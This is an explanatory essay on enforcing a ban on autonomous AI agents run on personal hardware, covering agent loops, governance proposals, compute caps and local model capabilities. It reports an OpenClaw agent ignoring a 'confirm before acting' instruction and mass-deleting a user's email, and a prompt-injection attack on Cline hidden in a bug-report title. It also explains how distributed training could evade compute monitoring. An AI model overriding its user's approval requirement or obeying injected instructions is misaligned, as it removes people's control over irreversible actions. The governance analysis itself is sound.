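# Enforcing a ban on autonomous AI when models run on personal devices

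## What would a ban on AI autonomy forbid?

An autonomy ban forbids running AI systems that take a series of actions without a person approving the steps. The rationale is that a system does less damage when a person reviews its output before it takes effect. A company that rents out a model from its own data centre could enforce the ban among its customers. When someone downloads a model and runs it on a laptop, nobody is in that position, and it is unclear whether a government could enforce the ban without watching what people do on their own computers. That depends largely on what exactly the ban covers.

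### Weights, training and inference

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines the weights with an input to compute an output. To train the network, software runs examples through it, scores the results, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the trained network to get outputs. A text model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

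Training takes far more computation than inference. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human AI, estimates that training a leading model takes 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, and inference takes about two per weight for each token of output. Developers train on trillions of tokens, so training a model takes trillions of times as much arithmetic as generating one token. Training therefore needs a large facility, and proposals to cap it target those facilities, but inference can run on any device that can hold the weights.

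Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access to the models, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copy and modify. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It cannot open a mailbox. An agent is a model joined to a second, quite ordinary program that lets it choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Suppose a user wants to clear an inbox:

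1. The user types an instruction: delete the newsletters, accept the meeting invitations that fit the calendar, leave the rest.
2. The controlling program passes this to the model, along with a description of the available tools, such as "list messages", "read message", "delete message" and "send reply".
3. The model outputs text that names a tool and its settings, for instance a request to list the fifty newest messages.
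4. The controlling program picks the request out of that text, carries it out on the mail account, and adds the result (fifty senders and subject lines) to the text that the model receives next.
5. The model outputs another request, perhaps to delete message 3, and the cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches some limit.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write this cycle as one line of code: `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()`. The model's output determines both whether to continue and which step to take next.

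A user might run the same downloaded model on the same laptop and inbox on three evenings. On Monday the user pastes in the fifty subject lines and asks which of them look like newsletters. The model outputs a list, and the user deletes the messages by hand. On Tuesday the user starts the agent loop, but the controlling program stops before each action, such as deleting a message, and shows a button to approve or reject it. On Wednesday the user removes the button, starts the loop at eleven and goes to bed. By morning the agent has deleted thirty messages and sent six replies.

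An autonomy ban would permit how the model was used on Monday and Tuesday but forbid how it was used on Wednesday. The weights and hardware are identical on all three evenings, and the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday may be a single setting in the controlling program. An inspector who seized the laptop and found the model on it would learn only that any of the three uses was possible. The ban applies to a pattern of use, which leaves far less evidence than an object does.

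### Borderline cases

Real use is more complicated than the three evenings, most obviously because users can give blanket approval. A user who clicks "approve all" at eleven and goes to bed has in one sense approved every step, though she has seen none of them. Standing permissions fall between that click and Tuesday's button. She might approve all deletions, all deletions of mail from one sender, or all replies under twenty words. At some point in this range she no longer knows what she is allowing to happen, and it isn't obvious where that point is. A user who formally complies by pressing "yes" two hundred times without reading doesn't know either.

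Scheduled scripts also make the line hard to draw, because they can act unattended without being agents. Mail programs have long deleted messages by fixed rules, and people don't usually think of a spam filter as an agent. A script could also run a model every night to judge whether each message is a newsletter, then delete the ones the model identifies. The model would make a judgement but could not choose a new kind of action. Other scheduled programs are real agents. OpenClaw, a free assistant program that runs on the user's own computer, has a feature called a heartbeat, which runs the model every thirty minutes by default. The model then looks for anything that needs attention, without a prompt from the user.

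Approval can also come after the fact. For example, an agent could move messages to a holding folder overnight instead of deleting them, and the user could review the folder in the morning. For deletions, this is nearly as good as approval in advance, since she can restore any message. It doesn't help with replies the agent has already sent.

It also matters whether the approval step is an instruction to the model or a check in the program that controls it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told her OpenClaw assistant to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her inbox en masse. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the program. Such an instruction is only text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it. A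 check in the controlling program would block the deletion until the check passed. OpenClaw supports both methods. Its documentation describes "standing orders", text that the program inserts into every session, and "hooks", code that can intercept each use of a tool. A user who relied on standing orders could believe she was obeying the law while her agent broke it.

Some people will run an agent without knowing it. Krebs on Security also described an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. The attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report, then exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update. This put OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. A ban on running agents has to specify whether it applies to those owners.

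### Who proposes limits, and how far they go

Mitchell and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download, have the most categorical title. They sort systems into five levels by how much of a program's course the model controls. Applied to the inbox, the levels look like this:

| Level | What the model controls | In the inbox |
|---|---|---|
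| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Summarises a message for the user |
| Router | Which of several fixed branches runs | Labels a message "newsletter"; fixed code files it |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what settings | Selects "delete" and a message number |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | Works through the whole inbox |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system writes and runs | Writes its own mail-sorting script and runs it |

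They oppose only the last row, "fully autonomous" systems, which they define as those "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Their clearest argument is about security. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can reach and can, for example, block communication with third parties, but an agent that writes new code can open breaches that no developer foresaw. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. Their argument that risk rises with autonomy is based on a reading of product material and earlier research against fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness, and they did not measure how often harm occurs at each level.

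The scale also has no rung for human approval. Wednesday's unattended agent is a multi-step agent, and their objection does not reach it as long as it sticks to the tools its developer supplied. Conversely, an agent that writes a short script and runs it fits the description in the last row even if a person reads the script first. (The words "beyond predefined constraints" may be there to let such cases off, and the table itself omits them.)

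Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, sees danger in systems that combine high degrees of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to take on new tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). A self-driving car, for example, has autonomy but not generality. He would make those who build and provide systems with high degrees of all three, but not end users, strictly liable for harm, meaning liable without proof of fault. Weak, narrow or passive systems could be subject to ordinary liability instead, and he gives a "capable and trustworthy but limited personal assistant" as an example of a system with a lighter burden.

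His proposed regulation rises in tiers:

- A system strong in one property faces no requirements before training, and before deployment perhaps a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low.
- With two strong properties, the developer must register before training, and deployment requires an approved safety case and independent audits.
- With all three, a national authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts, and the deployed system needs, among other things, a kill switch that nobody can remove.
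- Outright prohibition begins only above fixed limits on computation, and even that lasts only until an international agreement lifts them.

The inbox agent is general and autonomous but presumably short of expert level, so it would probably fall into the second group. The law would burden its developer but allow people to use it.

Under Aguirre's test, a system is strongly autonomous if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform, many-step tasks" without significant human oversight, and passive only if it stays limited "even under modest modification". Connecting an open-weight model to an agent loop is a very modest modification, and Aguirre concedes that a very general and capable system may be hard to build in a form that nobody can easily make autonomous. If the test depends on what a system could easily become, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all get the same score. That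 makes sense for a duty on developers, who have to answer for what others will do with their model, but it gives a government no way to tell lawful use from unlawful use. Aguirre does write that worldwide limits on computation would need no "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance", but his reason is that a handful of hardware companies could carry them out, which does not apply to a rule about how people use models they already have.

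The third text is softer still. It is a scenario about Tool AI, meaning powerful, controllable systems with limited agency, built to assist people rather than act autonomously. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, commissioned it from Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who explore whether such tools could deliver many of the benefits that others expect from artificial general intelligence. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents it and their second scenario, about decentralised technology, as starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements". One commenter on the launch post was surprised that so many of the interviewed experts favoured Tool AI for the near term, since in a survey he had run on the Effective Altruism Forum only one vote in 39 went to banning AI agents. A member of the project's team replied that people mostly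 saw Tool AI as an interim solution. A poll of 39 self-selected forum readers proves little, but it is consistent with the other evidence that a permanent ban on agents has few visible backers, even among people who worry about AI.

None of the three texts would ban all autonomy. Actual restrictions have also been partial. In March 2026 the Chinese government, citing security, limited the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks. The rule did not cover use at home.

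The autonomy ban examined below is stricter than anything Aguirre, Mitchell and colleagues or the Foresight Institute propose. It forbids *running* an AI system that takes a series of actions unless a person approves each action before it takes effect, through a check that the model's output cannot skip. Neither blanket approval nor approval after the fact is enough. The ban binds private users as well as companies. It allows a fixed script, even one that calls a model to label something, but a script with enough branches and model calls is effectively an agent, so any line between the two will be somewhat arbitrary. A narrower ban would not obviously be easier to enforce. If it covered only agents that write their own code, an inspector would have to know what an agent did, as well as that it ran.

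### Fully local and hybrid agents

An agent consists of a controlling program and a model, which can run on different machines. In a fully local agent, both run on the user's own hardware. In a hybrid agent, the controlling program runs on the user's device but calls a model that a provider hosts elsewhere. People describe both kinds as agents that "run on your computer", which can be confusing because only a fully local agent works without an outside company.

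OpenClaw can be either. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under another name, and anyone can inspect or change its code. Users talk to it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Signal, and it can manage mail and calendars, browse the web and run programs. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* shows how to set up a hybrid agent. It requires a machine that stays on, which can be an old desktop, and an access key for the models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Each time round the loop, the program sends text to Anthropic, including any email it has just read, and waits for the model's output. Anthropic could in principle notice Wednesday's pattern and cut the user off.

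The chip maker NVIDIA publishes instructions for the local arrangement, in which OpenClaw connects to a model on the same hardware, and promises that no data leaves the machine unless the user adds cloud or external integrations. Clearing an inbox normally requires one such integration because the mail is stored on a mail company's server, but that company sees only what happens to the messages, not the model's instructions or output. According to the *Local models* page of OpenClaw's documentation, a comfortable agent loop requires about $30,000 of equipment or more, and a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can handle only lighter prompts, and more slowly. A user can nonetheless switch from the hybrid arrangement to the local one by pointing the same program at a different model, and the one company that could have seen the whole loop is then no longer involved.

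## Why can a cap on training compute be checked at a few sites?

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes so much hardware in one place that outsiders can find the site from satellite images, electricity use and sales records. The developer therefore can't hide as easily as someone who runs a finished model at home. A training cap, which forbids or licenses training runs above a set amount of compute, relies on being able to find these sites.

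### Signs of a large training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Later runs are probably larger, because frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. At that speed, training Grok 4 would take about 16,000 years on one H100 and about two months on 100,000 of them, or four months at half that speed.

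Those chips have to sit close together. Each works on its own share of the training text, and after every step they combine their proposed changes to the weights before starting the next. Data centres therefore link them at 400 gigabits a second or more, thousands of times the speed of a home connection. Rahman (2026) adds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that technicians can maintain the hardware more easily at one site.

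An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images, and gives off heat that thermal cameras can detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that burying the lines would take a long time and that the digging would be visible to satellites. It suggests that inspectors visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a secret data centre.

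The chips also come from very few firms. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. Most of the buyers are easy to identify too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

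The latest count by Epoch AI covers 99 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The smallest are under 50 megawatts and the largest over 1,000. Epoch has no power to inspect sites, so it relies on company announcements, news, satellite images and permits. This method also works across borders. Epoch has estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But in September 2026, when the list had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that they held only 44% of global AI compute. A government that could demand sales records would presumably find much of the rest.

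### The MIRI agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for a training cap, a draft international agreement led by the United States and China. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They concede that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet.

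The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and open its code and data to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques from an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For models that already exist when the agreement starts, the limit on further training is 10²³.

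These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. MIRI argues that the limit should be cautious because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

An inspector can't see a FLOP count from outside a building, so the draft adds a rule about hardware. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. The number follows from the training limits. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and at half its rated 8-bit speed it performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second, so the owner of an unregistered cluster could reach the reporting threshold in a week but would need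 about 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the prohibited range at 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues work this out for clusters of different sizes and give a date by which authorities should have registered each. They also rate how useful various methods would be for finding them:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Value of satellite and aerial images |
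|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | None |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never | None |

A cap can be checked at a few sites only if it is set near the frontier. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find clusters down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For clusters that small, the authorities would depend on sales records, interviews, undercover purchases and informants. MIRI admits elsewhere that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

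Inspectors still have to check what the chips in a declared facility are doing. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them and compare the results. Inspectors could also require slow cables between the chips, because training needs far more communication between chips than inference does. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off.

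Software can do some of the checking. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses readings from the chips to tell training from other work, tested on nine chip models against 20 families of evasion tricks. It was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43 to 87% of the time on the hardest unexpected workloads, including disguised ones. It is therefore useful for flagging possible training, but hardly a replacement for on-site inspection.

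### What the agreement leaves alone

Most people would never come near the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, as MIRI intended. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 48 to 160 home PCs would fit under the limit. An annotation in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes 16 as twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe. Adopting that lower limit would make little difference to households, because 24 to 80 PCs would still fit under it.

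Even for training, the exemption is safe only as long as training doesn't become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, what takes 16 H100s today would take one H100 in about two and a half years, and a single home PC in three and a half to just over four and a half years. They warn that in the end "widespread consumer computers would become dangerous". This is why the draft also bans research into more efficient training. Enforcing that ban would be far more intrusive than counting chips, since it would involve interviewing researchers and checking where they work.

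The draft is meant to stop new training while people go on using present-day AI. Scher and colleagues write that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". They count 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Since many of these will be open-weight, they conclude that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", although they think large modifications could be prevented.

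They also have doubts about monitoring inference inside the inspected facilities. They think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous, and that the second check might become impossible as models improve. Even though their plan would send American and Chinese inspectors into data centres and restrict what scientists may study, they treat the private use of released models as out of reach.

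### Training spread over many small sites

Under the original draft, a developer could split a large cluster into nodes, each too small to require registration, and train one model across all of them over the internet. MIRI has since tried to fix this weakness. Kryś, Sharma and Egan call such training distributed when the nodes are separate clusters, and decentralised when a community contributes the hardware. They warn that both methods could make training harder to detect. Decentralised training would be difficult to keep secret, though, because it requires recruiting contributors.

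Distributed training used to be impractical because the nodes had to exchange so much data. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic. Each node trains its own copy of the model independently for a number of steps. The nodes then compress and share their changes to the weights, average them, and continue training from the result. If they share every 20 steps instead of every step, they communicate a twentieth as often, and compression makes each exchange smaller.

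Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much training an evader could do in two years with consumer-grade internet and nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents. He multiplies the number of operations performed by two factors. The first accounts for copies of the model drifting apart as they train separately, which means that averaging them wastes some of the work. The second accounts for small nodes being unable to hold a large model, which forces the evader to overtrain a small one. The result is the amount of well-organised, single-site compute that would produce an equally good model.

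| Target (after the first factor only) | Nodes | Hardware cost | Equivalent single-site compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

For the Llama-sized run the two factors are 0.15 and 0.32, so only about 5% of the operations contribute to the model's quality. Reaching the 10²⁶ target costs more than 120 times as much as reaching the 10²⁵ one, and the resulting model has about three times as much effective compute. These figures are extrapolated from smaller published experiments. Rahman says they mostly err towards underestimating the evader's performance, so a real evader might do better.

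The draft already forbade all this, since it counts chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster. But an evader whose node was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger cluster. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced an amendment that also requires a cluster to register if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

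Memory matters because older chips have a lot of it relative to their speed. In the Llama-sized run, each node has 50 A100s, the H100's predecessor. Their combined speed is just under the original limit, but they hold 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Under the amendment, a node could have only 16 of them. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes. The evader would then need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret.

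That seems right for frontier-scale training. It is less convincing at the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Rahman's evader reaches with two nodes of 16 H100s each. Neither node exceeds 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the amendment doesn't affect them.

### Why the same answer fails for inference

The amendment works by forcing an evader to use more nodes, each of which is another chance of discovery. If, for illustration, the authorities had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any given node, they would have a 46% chance of finding at least one in a network of 625 nodes and a 99% chance in a network of 4,706. Finding one may be enough to expose the others, because the nodes have to communicate and inspectors may be able to trace their connections.

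Inference on a finished model can run on one device, which gives the authorities a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting it in the same example. The device doesn't need to exchange data with others, and nobody has to buy chips in bulk or hire technicians. Slow cables between chips, which could stop a data centre from training, make no difference to a model that fits on one machine. If the authorities catch someone running an illegal agent, her laptop doesn't lead them to anyone else's, so they would have to find each offender separately.

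Lowering the registration threshold would not help either. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which people buy for games, has less than a fiftieth of the memory threshold in MIRI's amendment. If a government lowered the threshold far enough to include such cards, it would have a very long list of computers and their owners, but it could not tell from the list which computers had run an agent overnight without anyone's approval.

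## What can laptops, phones and small servers run?

By late 2026, a gaming PC or a good laptop could run models that came close to the best commercial models of six months earlier, according to their developers' own tests. The largest open-weight models were still far too big for any household machine. Which models a device can run depends mainly on how much memory it has and how fast it can read that memory.

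### Memory and speed

To run a model at a useful speed, a device has to hold all the weights in memory. Developers also call weights parameters, and the "27B" in a model's name means that it has 27 billion of them. The memory they need follows from how many bits the device uses for each one:

> memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. At that precision a 27B model takes 54 gigabytes, more than any gaming card holds. Most people who run models at home therefore use quantised versions, which have fewer bits per weight. At 4 bits the same model takes 13.5 gigabytes.

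Quantisation is a form of rounding. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale factor for each block, and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 points on that scale. The scale factors also take up space, so a 4-bit model needs slightly more than half a byte per weight. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes in its estimates.

Speed depends on how quickly the chip can fetch the weights. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight it uses from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, reads about 1,008 gigabytes a second. It needs 13 milliseconds to read a 13.5-gigabyte model once, but less than one millisecond for the 54 billion operations that produce a token. The ceiling on speed is therefore:

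> tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

For the 27B model on this card, that gives about 75 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as most people read.

That example assumes a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. One such model is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in December 2026. It sends each token through 8 of its 256 experts plus one that is always active, so it uses about 3.8 billion of its 35 billion main weights, according to Faisal (2026), *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*. The device still needs room for all the experts, because the next token may go to different ones, but it reads only about a tenth of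 the weights for each token.

Real speeds are lower than the formula allows. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, gives figures for a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip, which reads 546 gigabytes a second. A dense 70B model at 4 bits reads about 40 gigabytes per token, so its ceiling is 14 tokens a second, but it runs at 8 to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, with 5.1 billion active parameters, has a ceiling of about 200 but reaches only 40 to 60, presumably because the rest of the work per token doesn't shrink with the active weights. Developers can partly get around the ceiling with models that guess several tokens ahead and then check the guesses in a single pass over the weights, so that one pass yields more than one token.

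An agent also needs memory for its context, the text it is working with. The model caches intermediate results for every token of that text to avoid recomputing them. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes of cache for 8,000 tokens. That cache, a 4-bit 27B model and 2 gigabytes for other software nearly fill a 24-gigabyte card. At 20,000 tokens the cache would take about 16 gigabytes, and the model would no longer fit.

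This affects agents more than chatbots because every turn of the agent loop adds text. Long contexts also slow generation, by 30 to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens on recent MacBook Pros, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. But Epoch's allowance is probably larger than current models need. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has 24 attention heads (the parts of the network that use earlier tokens), which share 4 sets of stored results, according to its model card. Its cache is therefore a sixth of the size it would be if each head had its own set.

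### Four examples

The table applies both formulas to four models at exactly 4 bits per weight, ignoring the cache. The phone's bandwidth is typical for the type of memory in recent high-end phones.

| Model | Device | Size of weights | Device memory | Read per token | Bandwidth | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, dense | High-end phone | 2 GB | 12 GB | 2 GB | about 70 GB/s | 35 tokens/s |
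| 35B, 3B active | Laptop with Apple's basic M4 chip | 17.5 GB | 32 GB | 1.5 GB | 120 GB/s | 80 tokens/s |
| 27B, dense | Gaming PC with an RTX 4090 | 13.5 GB | 24 GB | 13.5 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 75 tokens/s |
| 2.8 trillion, 104B active | MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip | 1,400 GB | 128 GB | 52 GB | 614 GB/s | Does not fit |

Google makes two small versions of its open-weight Gemma 4 for phones and similar devices. The smaller one, E2B, takes about 1.5 gigabytes and generates more than 60 tokens a second, according to Intelligibberish (2026), a minor blog that doesn't name the device. The investor Tomasz Tunguz claims that the larger one, E4B, matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of May 2024. His comparison appears to rest on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, which reveals little about whether a model can keep track of a fifty-step task. Phones also slow down when they get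 hot, and their operating systems suspend many background apps, so they are poorly suited to running an agent all night.

The laptop's speed in this example depends on the model's mixture-of-experts design. A dense 35B model on the same machine could generate at most 7 tokens a second instead of 80. A model's name can also understate the memory it needs. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion main parameters plus about 20.5 billion in a table for looking up short sequences of tokens. Together they take up 28 gigabytes at 4 bits, which leaves little room on a 32-gigabyte laptop. The user could probably keep the table in slower storage, since the model needs only a few of its rows for each token.

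Real speed on the gaming card is, at a reasonable guess, about half the ceiling. Intelligibberish reports just over 30 tokens a second for the dense Gemma 4 31B on a 24-gigabyte card, while the formula gives 65 for an RTX 4090. Even 35 tokens a second comes to about a million tokens in eight hours, so a user who leaves an agent working on her inbox overnight doesn't need a fast machine.

The last row is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and weights already in a 4-bit format. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). This is somewhat more than the formula gives, because of the scale factors and perhaps some parts at higher precision. Holding the model in memory would take 13 of the largest MacBook Pros or 65 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes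 each. Data-centre chips with that much combined memory would exceed the 1,280 gigabytes at which MIRI's amended draft requires registration.

A user could leave the weights on a laptop's solid-state drive and read the active ones from there for each token. At 7 gigabytes a second, a typical speed for a good drive, each token would take more than seven seconds. The agent would produce about 4,000 tokens overnight, enough for perhaps a few dozen very short actions.

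### Hardware and models in late 2026

The most capable laptops and small desktop machines use unified memory, which the main processor and graphics processor share. A gaming card has its own memory, which is faster but much smaller. Apple has sold MacBook Pros with 128 gigabytes of unified memory since late 2023, and the current M5 Max version came out in March 2026. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work that went on sale in October 2025, also has 128 gigabytes but reads its memory at only 273 gigabytes a second, less than half the speed of the M5 Max. It can hold large models but runs dense ones slowly, generating at most 20 tokens a second with a 27B model.

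*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that would fit on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro and generate at least five tokens a second. Its scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. In May 2024 the best such model scored 10, and in May 2026 it scored 47. The memory limit was the same throughout, so nearly all of the improvement came from better models and better quantisation. These were some of the leading models in May 2026:

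| Model | Parameters | Size after quantisation | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B, 13B active | 80.8 GB | 47 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27B, dense | 15 GB | 46 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35B, 3B active | 19 GB | 43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B, dense | 17 GB | 39 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117B, 5.1B active | 63 GB | 33 |

At 4 bits, DeepSeek V4 Flash would take 142 gigabytes, too much to fit in 128. An independent programmer got it down to 80.8 gigabytes by storing the experts at about 2 bits per weight and the more sensitive parts at 8. But Artificial Analysis tested the full-precision models on hosted servers, and the versions that people run at home are worse. The article puts the loss at 1 to 3 points for dense models at 4 bits and slightly more for the 2-bit mixture. DeepSeek V4 Flash's one-point lead over Qwen3.6 27B could therefore disappear on a laptop. By then, a model that fits on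 a gaming card was about as good as anything that fits in 128 gigabytes.

Newer models have since replaced some of these. The Qwen release notes list Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, two days after a version with 2.4 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model would take up 1.2 terabytes. The best open-weight models are therefore far larger than the best ones a household can run, though the reported gap in ability is narrower.

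### Scores on agent tasks

General knowledge tests show little about whether a model can work through a series of actions. Agentic benchmarks give the model tools and a task, then check the result. In Terminal-Bench the model works through a computer's command line, and in SWE-bench Pro it has to fix problems in existing software projects. The Qwen model card compares Qwen3.8-27B with its predecessor, with Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer-30B, and with Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's leading model when it came out in February 2026:

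| Percentage score | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Muse Glimmer-30B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 63.4 | 51.7 | 78.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7 | 53.5 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing a whole project) | 42.3 | 36.2 | Not given | 47.6 |

On another software test, DeepSWE 1.1, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.2% where Qwen3.6-27B had scored 13.3% less than four months earlier.

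Alibaba produced this table itself. An agent's score also depends on the program that controls it, called a harness. According to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*, Alibaba ran the models through the Claude Code harness but used the officially reported score for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. That row, in which the small model beats Opus, therefore compares results from two set-ups. DataNorth's description may not cover every test, because the model card labels its Terminal-Bench row with another harness, Terminus.

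Alibaba's tests also allowed a context of 256,000 tokens. A user with a 4-bit copy and a shorter context would probably get somewhat lower scores. All of these tests are about programming, and a model that repairs code well may be worse at judging which meeting invitations to accept.

People who run such models report a similar change, though. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman, who runs a local AI company, recalled that a year earlier no local model could work successfully inside Claude Code. The first that could was GLM-4.5, a Chinese model from July 2025, and even its smaller Air version needed at least four RTX 3090 gaming cards or one expensive workstation card. By the time of his talk, he said, a single RTX 3090 could run a much more capable model. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but anyone with the same card can easily check it.

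### How far behind the frontier are they?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming card trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. It set a size limit based on the largest model that would fit on the top card of the time at 4 bits per parameter. That limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090, which Epoch priced at under $2,500. Epoch then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best open-weight models below the limit and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average gap in time between the lines.

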